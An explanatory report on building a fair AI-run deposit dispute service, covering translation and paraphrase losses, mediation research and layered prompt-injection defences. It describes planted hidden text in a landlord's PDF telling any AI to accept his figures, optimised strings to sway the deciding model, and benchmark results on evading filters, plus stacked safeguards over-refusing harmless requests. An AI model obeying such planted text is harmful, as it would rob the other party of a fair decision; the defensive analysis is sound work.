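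No figure is available for how often this happens in Turkish, but models tend to make claims sound more certain when they reword them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword English findings from science and medicine, only some of which were hedged. Depending on the model, 30 to 49 per cent of the reworded findings expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times likelier to raise certainty than to lower it. With medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20 per cent of cases after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem. A service that translates, paraphrases and then summarises a submission could lose a hedge at any of those steps.

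Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared human and machine translations and found that only machine translation narrowed the range of words used, particularly words about knowledge and belief.

### Sources, politeness, legal terms and names

Some languages mark how a speaker knows something. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) explains that such markers distinguish what a person saw from what they inferred or heard. If a neighbour writes that the movers scratched the wall, "çizdiler" suggests she saw it, and "çizmişler" suggests she heard about it or worked it out later. Both become "they scratched it" in English unless the translator adds "apparently". A decision-maker should give hearsay less weight, but may not be able to recognise it in the translation.

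Even translations that score well can lose politeness and closeness. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found that 10.3 to 12.2 per cent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations ranked in the top quarter by an automatic quality score still failed a checklist of what the conversation required. One translation turned casual Korean between friends into formal Arabic and used masculine grammar for a female speaker.

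Legal terms often have no exact equivalent in another language. In English, "deposit" can mean money held against damage to a flat or money paid to reserve it. In Turkish, the first is usually called "depozito" and the second "kapora". Law students who assessed machine translations of legal texts into Indian languages for *MILPaC* (2023) found that one system made mostly trivial punctuation errors but often got legal terms wrong.

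Mistranslated names, dates and pronouns have caused the worst reported harm, in American asylum cases. The AI Incident Database reports that automated translation changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan refugee's Pashto statement. The statement then seemed to contradict her interviews, and a judge rejected her claim. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a woman who had suffered abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial term for her father. The software translated this as "my boss", and she was at first denied asylum. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reports that one translator found machine-translation problems in 40 per cent of his Afghan cases. All these accounts come from the same network of human translators, who see the cases that went wrong, so the accounts don't give an error rate. The tools are also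 several years old.

Software can check for some translation errors. Yin compared the numbers and length of each translation with those of the original and flagged 19 of the 419 items. A dispute service could check dates and sums the same way. Converted units or calendars would cause some false alarms, and the check would miss a change from "I" to "we".

### How an interpreter's style changes a witness's credibility

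Courts have dealt with this problem for much longer, and researchers have studied how it affects jurors. The best-known work is Susan Berk-Seligson's book *The Bilingual Courtroom*, first published in 1990. Sandra Hale reports in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research* that Berk-Seligson recorded 114 hours of American court proceedings with 18 interpreters. The interpreters often added hedges and polite forms. For example, when one defendant said in Spanish that a house was small, the interpreter began the answer with "Well".

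Berk-Seligson then played mock jurors two English interpretations of the same Spanish testimony. Jurors rated the witness more negatively when the interpretation kept the witness's hedges. In another test, keeping polite words such as "sir" made the witness seem more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. According to research described in the Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures*, formal English also improved impressions of witnesses, while the passive voice made them seem less intelligent or trustworthy.

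Hale's experiments varied the whole style of testimony. A polished interpretation, with hesitations and hedges removed, scored best on credibility, competence and intelligence. An interpretation that copied the witness's style as closely as possible got almost the same ratings from English speakers as the original did from Spanish speakers. A faithful interpretation is therefore possible, at least between those two languages, though Hale wants tests with larger samples and other language pairs.

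If a translating model smooths every sentence, its output would probably resemble the polished version. Removing the tenant's "may have" would make her sound more reliable, but it would also turn her statement into an admission of the damage. An English-speaking tenant who rambles would get no such polish. Nobody appears to have tested whether these style effects carry over to a deciding model, although the models that Seo and colleagues tested also rated hesitant claims the least persuasive.

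Negatively phrased questions also cause problems in translation. Hale recounts a case in which a lawyer suggested to an Aboriginal witness that an old man hadn't gone in a boat, and the witness answered "Yes", meaning that he had not. If a form or interviewing model uses the question "You didn't damage the wall, did you?", it could record the opposite of what the party meant. The positive question "Did you mark the wall?" is safer.

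### When only one party needs translation

If the service leaves both statements in their original languages, the model compares Turkish with English. Zhou and colleagues tested such comparisons with multiple-choice questions, pairing a correct answer in one language with a wrong answer in another. They measured

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

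Most judges leaned towards English when the question was in English, as an operator's instructions normally would be. Unfamiliarity with the other language, measured by perplexity, explained only part of this preference.

Yin found no such preference. When the judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they declared a tie 82 to 98 per cent of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Yin's judges could declare a tie, while those of Zhou and colleagues had to pick one answer, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different models. An operator should run this test on its own model and languages.

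Translating the Turkish statement removes that bias but creates another inequality. The landlord's exact words reach the model, including his emphasis and any string he has optimised to sway it, while the tenant's case arrives in the translator's words, which she can't check. A dishonest party who speaks both languages can file in English to keep such a string intact, or in Turkish to attack the translator.

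### Making translation fairer

The operator could also have a model paraphrase the landlord's English, so that neither side's original wording reaches the AI handling the dispute. This breaks his optimised strings, but it exposes his statement to the same losses as hers without restoring what hers lost. Translating both statements into a third language has a similar effect, and neither party can then read the version the AI reads.

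Back-translation lets the tenant check the result without knowing English. A second system translates the English back into Turkish, and she compares it with what she wrote. If the English says "I scratched", the Turkish will probably come back as "çizdim", and she can see that the translation dropped her doubt. But "when I moved" will come back as "taşındığımda", exactly what she wrote, although the English no longer makes clear which move she meant. Translating back into Turkish can also introduce a new mistake and make a good translation look bad. She may also trust a wrong translation because it reads smoothly. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that clumsy wording damages readers' trust in a translation more than wrong content does.

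A professional translator can ask her which move she meant, and is the best choice when a lot depends on a short statement. Her 118 words would take little time to translate, but three years of messages with the landlord would take much longer, so a service might have a person translate only the disputed passages. Human translators also need instructions, since the court interpreters in Berk-Seligson's and Hale's studies changed hedges and politeness without meaning to.

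The operator can also have the model decide the case twice, once from the originals and once from the translations, and compare the awards. Fu and Liu found that combining several models' verdicts made judgments more consistent across languages, but comparing the two awards gives the operator more information than combining them, because an optimised string that works only in its original wording would change only one of them. A plain instruction would probably change both, so the comparison would not reveal it.

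If verdicts changed as often as in Yin's comparison of English and Chinese, about 110 to 140 of every 1,000 cases would need human review even without an attack. The reviewer should read both languages, because someone who reads only the English can't see that the tenant wrote "olabilirim".

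## What does a party lose when its case is restated?

A model that paraphrases or summarises a party's case puts it in different words, as a translator does. Human mediators have long done this deliberately, in front of the parties. Their experience helps show which losses matter and what makes a restatement fair.

### How mediators restate

Christopher Moore's *The Mediation Process*, a widely used manual first published in 1986, distinguishes several techniques. In a restatement, the mediator repeats the substance in the party's own words. In a paraphrase, the mediator uses different words with the same meaning. Reframing changes how the parties see the issue, for example by turning an accusation into a need that the other side could meet. Suppose the tenant and landlord meet a mediator and speak more bluntly than they wrote:

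| Technique | What the party says | What the mediator says |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Tenant: "He never lifted a finger in three years, and now he's robbing me." | "He never lifted a finger in three years." |
| Paraphrase | The same | "You feel he neglected the flat and is now taking money he isn't owed." |
| Reframing | The same | "You want evidence for anything he deducts." |
| Reframing | Landlord: "She wrecked my wall and she wants every cent back." | "You want whoever caused the damage to pay for it." |

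After the reframing, the two positions no longer conflict. Both sides could accept that the landlord may deduct for any damage he can show the tenant caused, and they can move on to the photographs and the inventory. But the reframing leaves out the three years and the accusation of bad faith. This matters little to the tenant in a mediation, because she can bring them up again and nobody will impose a result. In an adjudication, the three years are evidence, so a model that decides the dispute should not receive a reframed version of her case.

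### What researchers heard in recorded conversations

In 1979 the sociologists John Heritage and Rod Watson described how a speaker who sums up what another has said preserves part of it, deletes part and transforms the rest. They called such a summary a formulation. If the mediator responds to the tenant with "So the wall got damaged when you moved out", he preserves the wall and the move, deletes her doubt and the earlier marks, and transforms a scuff into damage.

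A formulation also calls for a yes or no, and Heritage and Watson found that conversation favours agreement. To disagree, the tenant would have to reopen something the mediator is treating as settled, and she may not want to seem difficult.

Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989) analysed a recorded divorce mediation and found what they called selective facilitation. The mediator never openly backed an outcome, but gave the couple more opportunity to discuss one option than the others. A summariser could have a similar effect by giving three sentences to one issue and half a sentence to another.

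Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin (1991) studied recordings of mediation sessions and mediators' accounts of neutrality. They found that the party who spoke first tended to set the terms of the discussion. The second party answered the charges instead of telling a separate story, and the mediator's questions and summaries built on the first party's account.

A party can lose its choice of framing when a service merges both submissions into a single account of the case. The landlord has something to justify if the account begins "This dispute concerns a withheld deposit", whereas the tenant does if it begins "This dispute concerns a damaged wall". Keeping two separate accounts is safer because the model then doesn't choose one opening for both parties.

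### Can the party object?

A mediator's restatement of a party's case is legitimate largely because the party hears it and can correct it at once. The other side hears the correction too, so both know which version the discussion will use.

People use this safeguard less than they might. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker report in *Disputing Neutrality* that some participants in mediation find the mediator biased but rarely tell them so, and very rarely during the hearing. They could study such an accusation only because a disputant happened to make one while they were recording a small-claims mediation. They traced this kind of impression partly to the mediator's summaries, which can look biased if they do not cover both sides' stories equally.

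A model that mediates in a chat can offer the same safeguard. In Hale and Gratch's staged jersey dispute, the sellers saw every message from the AI mediator and could answer it in their next turn. The AI mediators also reduced negative emotion significantly more than human ones did, so a model that intervenes openly can have some of the same effect as reframing. But the human mediators were novices recruited online, and the buyer was always a language model, so the study can't show how two angry people would have reacted.

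That safeguard is missing when an operator paraphrases submissions as a security filter. The tenant never sees the new version of her statement and may not know it exists, so she cannot object to it. The landlord may not see it either, although the award will depend on it.

### Why people want to speak for themselves

Psychologists call a person's chance to put their case to a decision-maker "voice", and they have studied its effects since the 1970s. In one early experiment, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and colleagues had students compete in a business game, accused them of spying on their rivals and put them on trial. Some students had their own representative present their case, as in an English or American court. In other trials, a single neutral investigator presented the evidence for both sides. Students were more satisfied when they had their own representative, whether they won or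 lost.

Thibaut and Walker argued that people want to control what the decision-maker hears because it helps them get a fair result. On that view, restating a party's case does no harm if the restatement leads to the same outcome as the original would have.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether voice matters even when it can't affect the decision. They had students draw up class schedules, with a goal for how many to complete. One group could give its opinion before the experimenter set the goal. Another could do so only after the experimenter had announced the goal, too late to change it. A third had no chance to comment. The students then rated how fairly the experimenter had treated them.

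Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest ratings, so influence over it did matter. But those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who never spoke, and feelings of control explained only part of the difference between the groups. People seem to value being listened to for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that they count. However, a laboratory quota matters much less than a month's rent, and nobody rewrote what the students said.

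Tom Tyler (1987) interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. He found that having a say made people feel fairly treated even when it didn't affect the result, but only if they believed the authority had considered their views. A tenant who learns that the model deciding her case never received her own sentences might reasonably doubt that it considered her views. It is an open question whether approving the restatement would make her feel better, since nobody appears to have run the Lind experiment with restated opinions.

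An operator that asks parties whether they are happy with their awards might miss the harm done by restating their cases. *An Integrative Framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises research in which people's satisfaction with a result depended more on its fairness, while their opinion of the institution depended more on the procedure. A landlord who recovers his 850 euros may be content with the award and still tell other landlords to avoid the service.

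### The right to be heard

The law also protects voice. Courts in many countries apply the principle *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). The United Nations' model law on commercial arbitration, which many countries have adopted, requires that each party receive "a full opportunity of presenting his case". When software alone makes a decision with legal effects, EU data protection law often entitles the person concerned to express their point of view and contest the result.

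These rules don't require the decision-maker to read every word. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading their case. The US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but added that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. In *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), a judge had said he hadn't managed to read a party's whole submission. The European Court of Human Rights confirmed that a court must properly examine what the parties file, but it found no breach because nothing showed that the judges had failed to do so.

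A faithful summary therefore doesn't by itself deny a party a hearing. The danger is a restatement that drops an argument when the decision-maker can't see the original. If the paraphrase omits the tenant's complaint to the council and the deciding model reads nothing else, no one considers her point about the landlord's motive.

The tenant might find this hard to put right afterwards. Bell (2025), in *Fabrication and Delegation*, a speech by the Chief Justice of New South Wales on AI in international arbitration, notes that Australian courts can refuse to enforce a foreign award if a breach of natural justice occurred in making it. The party resisting enforcement has to prove the breach, and judges interpret the broader public-policy exception narrowly. To prove that a paraphrase lost her argument, the tenant would need a copy of the paraphrase, so a service should keep a copy in each case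 and give it to the party on request.

### When the original wording hurts

Restating a case in neutral language might also help a party whose way of speaking would otherwise count against them for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

In the 1970s, William O'Barr and his colleagues at Duke University noticed that some witnesses in American courtrooms, often people of low social status, used many hedges, hesitations, polite forms and intensifiers such as "very". O'Barr called this style powerless speech. The researchers produced two versions of testimony from a real trial, with the same facts, one with these features and one without. Mock jurors found the witness less credible in the powerless version.

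O'Barr and John Conley later studied people who spoke for themselves in small-claims courts. Some organised their accounts around rules and who had broken them. Others told the story of a relationship, including motives and past slights, and judges often found these accounts hard to follow or irrelevant. The landlord's statement is the first type and the tenant's is the second.

Language models can react to dialect in a similar way. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what should happen to the person who had written or spoken them. The models were given no facts about any crime. On average, they convicted the person 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over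 a life sentence 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. The size of the effect may not carry over to a deposit dispute, because the newest model tested was GPT-4 and a real case would give the model more to go on than a few unrelated sentences. The same models tended to produce positive words when asked directly about Black people, so an operator who checked for bias by asking for their opinions would have missed it.

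Priest's complaint study suggests that neutral rewriting can shrink gaps like this, at least on one model. Restatement can also help the parties understand each other. Bell quotes Justice Aidan Xu of Singapore on a plan to add summaries to a system for the country's small claims tribunals, where people without lawyers often file unstructured material. Xu hoped the summaries would help the magistrate and also help the parties follow each other's case.

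These benefits depend on the rewriter understanding the party. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played recorded sentences in African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, whose job is to produce the official record. The reporters transcribed about 60 per cent of the sentences correctly and paraphrased about 33 per cent correctly. Nearly a third of the transcriptions got wrong who did what, when or where.

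A model may do better than the reporters, but it can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the tenant writes, "He been knew about that damp." In African American English this can mean that he has known for a long time. A rewriter that doesn't recognise the construction might produce "He knew about the damp", which loses her point that he ignored the problem for years and inspected only after she complained. An operator that restates submissions to protect dialect speakers should first have dialect speakers check the restatements.

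Standard wording can also erase a person's way of writing without changing any fact. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had people in India and the United States write short texts, with or without suggestions from an AI. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American style. When the American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator, it listed "cultural nuances" among the features it still expected to address (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*).

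### Summaries that lean to one side

A summariser can also favour one party through its choice of facts. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested how a model's assigned role affects its summaries. They had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Each model summarised every judgment as a judge, as a lawyer for each side and with no assigned role.

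They used other models to list the facts in each judgment, label them as good, bad or neutral for one side, and check which facts each summary kept. For criminal cases that side was the defence, and for private cases the plaintiff. The measure of tilt is

bias = share of favourable facts kept − share of unfavourable facts kept

A score of 0 means the summary kept helpful and harmful facts at the same rate. The opening section's one-sentence summary of the tenant's statement, "The tenant admits scuffing the wall, disputes the cleaning charge and asks for the full deposit", scores badly. Four of her facts help her: she cleaned the flat, the wall already had marks, the landlord never visited in three years, and he inspected only after her complaint. One fact, the scuffing, hurts her. The summary keeps one of the four helpful facts and the harmful one, so its bias is 0.25 − 1, or −0.75.

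The measured effects in the Swiss cases were far smaller. For the criminal judgments, in percentage points towards the defence:

| Role in the prompt | Bias, GPT-4o as checker | Bias, DeepSeek as checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Human-written summary from a law blog | 1.2 | 4.1 |

*Results for facts, from Cho and colleagues.*

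The summaries with no role favoured the defence at least as much as those written for a defence lawyer, which would not be expected if models simply favoured the side they were writing for. The scores also varied by several points between model combinations, and in private law the two checkers disagreed about which side the summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer favoured. More clearly, summaries written for lawyers left out more of the facts overall than summaries written for a judge or with no role.

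Three reviewers with Swiss legal training noticed a much stronger slant when they read the summaries of ten judgments. They rated every defence summary by o1 as favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. Because the counts of facts barely differed, the slant probably came from emphasis and argument. The sample was small, and the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately on criminal cases and less on private ones.

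A neutral service wouldn't tell its summariser to act as the landlord's lawyer. The prosecutor's prompt is closer to neutral because it required the model to consider evidence on both sides, but the resulting summaries still differed from those produced with the defence lawyer's prompt. Cho and colleagues also worry that a model could infer a role from earlier conversations without being assigned one. They did not test this, but an operator can rule it out by starting a fresh session for each submission, so that a model summarising a tenant's statement has no access to earlier conversations with her landlord's letting agency.

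Judgments are also easier to summarise than filings, because a court has already settled the facts in them. Like PARSE's fact check, the measure does not separately check how sure a party was. The researchers recommend that future work examine hedging and the language of certainty.

### Asking the party to confirm

In party confirmation, the service shows each party the processed version of its submission and lets the party correct it before anyone relies on it. This restores some of what a mediation session provides.

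The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator lets parties check summaries at two stages. According to AAA, they can first check and edit the summaries of their own submissions. The AI then summarizes the whole case, including the positions, key issues and timeline, and the parties can send comments on these summaries to the human arbitrator. Heep and colleagues write that the parties "must validate" the summaries. AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) are weaker, because they give parties only an opportunity to review and comment, and set no consequence for not responding.

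The comment stage is also nearly the last chance to correct a misreading. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for comments, and after that the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The parties' main protection is that the human arbitrator can read the full record, as Heep and colleagues point out. Parties before an automated adjudicator that reads only paraphrases would lack that protection, so it would matter much more that they confirm the paraphrases are accurate.

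#### Passive acceptance

The tenant may approve a bad summary because the neutral paraphrase is polite and roughly matches what she remembers writing, and she may assume that the system has kept the details that matter. Heritage and Watson found that people tend to accept summaries of their own words in conversation, and a "Confirm" button probably makes accepting one even easier. People who have trouble reading are the most likely to miss a mistake, and a rewriter is also more likely to misinterpret what they wrote.

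A wrong summary might even change what a party remembers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discuss it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false details. The misleading summaries increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbots increased them more. The tenant should remember her own hallway better than she would an article, but she is already unsure about the wall, so a wrong summary could still affect her memory of it.

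A low rate of corrections is therefore poor evidence that the summaries are accurate. If a share *e* of summaries contain an error and parties notice a share *c* of those errors, then

share of summaries corrected = e × c

Suppose parties correct 4 per cent of summaries. This could mean that 5 per cent contain an error and parties notice 80 per cent of those errors, or that 40 per cent contain an error and parties notice 10 per cent. To estimate *c*, the share of errors that parties notice, the operator could ask volunteers to describe a real dispute of their own and then show them a summary with one deliberate mistake. If 30 out of 100 notice it, *c* is about 0.3, and a correction rate of 4 per cent implies errors in roughly 13 per cent of summaries. Volunteers have less at stake than real parties and may read less carefully, so the true error rate could be lower.

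Specific questions should work better than a general request to confirm. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page marks them, and Cho and colleagues suggest showing users what a summary has left out. For the tenant, the software could show the two versions side by side and ask, "You wrote 'I'm not sure'. The new version leaves this out. Should it go back in?" It could also ask whether "damage" is a fair word for what she called a scuff. But she may not know that the word could cost her 700 euros, and explaining this would come close to giving one side legal advice. The software could avoid the problem by keeping "scuff".

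#### A second chance to attack

Confirmation also gives a dishonest party a second chance to influence what the deciding model reads. If the landlord can edit the summary of his case freely, he can add an instruction or a stock phrase after the filters have run. His addition then appears as part of the system's neutral summary, which a model may give more weight than a statement labelled as his. Even if he can't edit the summary, he can learn from it how the rewriter handles his wording and use that in his next case.

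Legal advice already treats commenting on the case summary as part of making the case. Mondaq's *Arbitration Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute* recommends clear headings and concise statements that an AI can read easily, and tells parties to learn when the system will ask for their input, particularly their comments on the summary. It also suggests a trial run on the AAA's Resolution Simulator, a separate, non-binding tool. This is sensible preparation, but a dishonest party could use trial runs to find wording that gets a better result.

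A service can narrow the opening by letting parties select text instead of writing it. The tenant would select a sentence in her original statement and mark it as missing from the summary or misstated there, and the software would correct the summary from that sentence. She could not introduce new claims this way, although an optimised string in the selected sentence could get into the summary with it. A clerk could handle the few corrections that need new words. The service should also show both sides each original statement next to its restatement, so that the landlord can report an error that favours the tenant.

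## How should the defences be combined and tested?

Each defence changes the text that the next one receives, so a service that combines several has to choose an order. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, treat a reordered set of filters as a different system, and warn that test results for one order do not apply to another.

The service should store the original file before processing it, because if a party later complains that a filter dropped a sentence, only the original can show whether it did. The service should check for hidden text next, before converting the file to plain text, because the check compares the page image with the text in the file.

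Character cleaning has to run before the detector, which could otherwise miss a disguised word. Strict cleaning can garble legitimate text, so the detector can get a strictly cleaned copy and the deciding model a copy with only stray invisible characters removed.

The detector has to run before any paraphrasing, because a rewriter may turn a planted instruction into a mild sentence that the detector misses, and then nobody learns that the party planted it. If the service translates a submission, it should run the detector on both the original and the translation, because a planted instruction may be aimed at the translator. Anything a party adds when confirming a restatement has to go through the same steps.

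Defences can also break one another. When researchers wrapped four defences for an AI agent's memory around one another, one component lost access to the stored data and failed on every question (*The Price of Safety*, 2026). They noticed the bug because it caused a crash, but they point out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. To catch such failures, a dispute service can send a known statement through the whole chain after every change and read what the deciding model receives.

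### The deposit dispute from filing to award

Suppose the landlord files his statement as a PDF with a white line in the footer that tells any AI to accept his figures. The tenant types hers into a text box and pastes in his message, "Ignore my last message, you can leave the wall as it is." One workable sequence is this:

| Step | What happens | What the service logs | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
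| Receipt | The service stores both originals unchanged | A hash and the time for each | Each party gets a receipt for its own file |
| Hidden text | Software finds the footer line and sets it aside | The passage, the page and the technical reason | The landlord at once; the tenant learns that text was removed, and reads it once he has had time to object |
| Characters | Software cleans a copy for the detector | Which characters changed, and where | A clerk, if someone asks |
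| Detector | It flags the quoted message | The passage, the score and the detector's version | A clerk, who reads the passage before the score; the tenant, who explains the quotation |
| Exchange | Each side reads the other's cleaned statement and replies | The replies, which go through the same checks | Both parties |
| Paraphrase | A model restates each statement in a separate call | Both restatements and the model's version | Each party, to correct its own; then both |
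| Decision runs | The deciding model reads the labelled statements in several versions, without the footer line or the report about it | Every prompt and every award | A reviewer, if the awards differ |
| Award | Software checks that the sum is no more than 1,200 euros | The award, the reasons and who approved it | Both parties |

The log should include the version of the model that actually answered. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one version of a model and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field returned with each call. A service that records only the version it requested could not tell whether a change of model was the reason two similar disputes came out differently.

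The log also has to be hard to alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes an append-only log in which an auditor can detect any later deletion or change. Each entry ties the hashes of the original and cleaned files to the model, the prompt, the time and the output. Secure hardware signs the entry, so an auditor can confirm the set-up without the agency publishing it. The human panel reads the original submission alongside the AI's report and records any disagreements with it. Bicakci stresses that such a record shows which model processed which input, but not whether the decision was right. He suggests a lighter version for small grants, and that version would suit a claim for 1,200 euros.

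### Why error rates do not multiply

If three filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and expect the three together to miss 0.1 per cent. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, that product is correct only if the filters fail independently, so that a miss by one says nothing about whether the others will miss too. For two filters that read the same text, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate:

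joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10 per cent, the pair misses 1 per cent of attacks when ρ is 0, 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent when ρ is 1, in which case the second filter adds nothing.

Yang measured this on 560 actions that a safety filter should block, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1 per cent of the time, but both missed 5.2 per cent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. With a third judge from the same company, independent errors would leave about one action missed by all three, but all three missed 26.

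A model paired with a different kind of filter did much better. Yang combined a judge with 174 fixed text patterns that ordinary software searches for. The patterns alone missed 13.4 per cent and the judge 10.5, so multiplying predicts 1.4 per cent, and the pair missed 1.3. To compare combinations, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Independent filters score their own number. The three judges scored 1.47, so the second and third together were worth about half a filter. Pairs of patterns and a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one.

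For a dispute service, this favours adding a few fixed patterns to a model that detects injections over adding another model. But the patterns missed 53 per cent of actions in a field they were not written for, and independence is of little use in a filter that misses that many. A filter's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to the system. An extra set of patterns cut the pattern filter's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting referral to a person as a miss, but caught nothing that combinations of three judges had let through. An operator should therefore measure how many more attacks the whole system stops with the new filter.

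The result can also depend on how testers count referrals to a person. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to human review. It missed 1.4 per cent if each referral counts as a catch and 9.8 per cent if it doesn't. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice. A dispute service that sends flagged statements to a clerk should count a flag as a catch only if the clerk would have caught the problem. It can test this by planting problem statements among those it sends.

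The results so far come from fixed examples. An attacker who can rehearse looks for text that gets past every filter at once, so the overlap between their blind spots matters more than their average performance. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, warns that layers which all rely on understanding meaning tend to fail together, and suggests this estimate:

P = (product of the miss rates)^(1−ρ) × (worst single miss rate)^ρ

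If the three filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, a ρ of 0.5 gives a combined miss rate of 1 per cent, ten times what it would be if they failed independently. The formula is an assumption about how failures combine, and ρ may rise when someone attacks the whole system.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards meant to stop Vicuna-7B, an older open chatbot, from answering harmful requests. They attacked each safeguard separately, then attacked six of them as one system. Based on the separate results, 47 per cent of attacks were expected to get past all six, but 57 per cent did. The best single safeguard of the six let through 65 per cent, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as expected.

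The seventh safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, cut the attack's success from 74 to 3 per cent by itself, and all seven together cut it to 2. But adding the other six made the chatbot refuse many more harmless requests. It refused 8 of 100 with no safeguards, 26 with the trained model alone and 83 with all seven. Those 83 included 23 that it had answered when each safeguard was used alone. Testing each filter separately on honest statements would not reveal refusals like these 23.

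### Fixed and adaptive tests compared

He and colleagues compared seven published defences under fixed and adaptive attacks. They used AgentDojo and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives the success rate of the best attack of each kind:

| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
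| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

*Results from He and colleagues. MELON checks a text by comparing the agent's behaviour with a hidden second run.*

The average nearly doubled, but not all of the rise is due to adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Success against the undefended model also rose by about 11 points, so a good part of the 20-point gap may come from the harder cases and stronger attacks. The 25 per cent success rate against Meta-SecAlign is 10 successes in 40 cases, so the true rate could be from about 13 to 41 per cent. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 11.5 points.

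PIGuard looked far better than sandwiching under fixed attacks but was much worse under adaptive ones, so an operator who chose between them on published fixed tests would probably have picked the weaker defence. These results agree with those of *The Attacker Moves Second*.

A test also has to run for enough rounds to expose leaks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to extract a secret from a model's prompt. With sandwiching, the secret leaked in 0.4 per cent of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8 per cent over 277 rounds. The paper calls tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds unreliable. Ordinary software that checked the model's output for the secret stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. A mediation service could use such a filter to keep a landlord's lowest acceptable figure out of messages to the tenant.

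### Running the same case more than once

An operator can also test each real case while deciding it. In consistency testing, the deciding model decides the same dispute several times, with changes that should not affect the result. Four runs can cover the original and the paraphrased statements, each with the tenant's first and with the landlord's first. If the awards differ by more than a set amount, a person decides.

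Suppose the runs on the original wording give the tenant 800 and 780 euros, and the runs on the paraphrase give her 560 and 540. The wording affects the award, but the numbers don't show why. The paraphrase may have dropped "I'm not sure" and turned her statement into an admission. Or her original may have contained a string that swayed the model in her favour, and the paraphrase altered it. A reviewer with both versions can quickly find a missing hedge but may never find the string.

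Used this way, the paraphrase serves as a check on the tenant's own words without replacing them. If all four awards agree, the service can rely on the run that used her original statement.

If the award changes with the order of the parties, the case may be close, but the change does not show which order gave the better answer. The order of the evidence can matter too. In the simulated Chinese civil trials described earlier, Chen and colleagues scored each judgment by how well it matched the real one. Changing the order of the evidence lowered the average score from 5.47 to 5.09. Making the plaintiff's side argue more strongly raised it to 5.82, and making the defendant's side do so lowered it to 4.91. The study used only 30 cases, and the scores do not show how many verdicts changed.

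To test for name bias, the software swaps the two parties' names throughout but keeps their roles the same. Swapping the roles would change the legal question, since the landlord may have to prove the damage. If the award changes, the model is responding to something that a name suggests, such as sex or ethnic origin. The service could then replace both names with "the tenant" and "the landlord" in every case, which takes less work than testing each time. Names in photographs and scanned invoices would need separate treatment.

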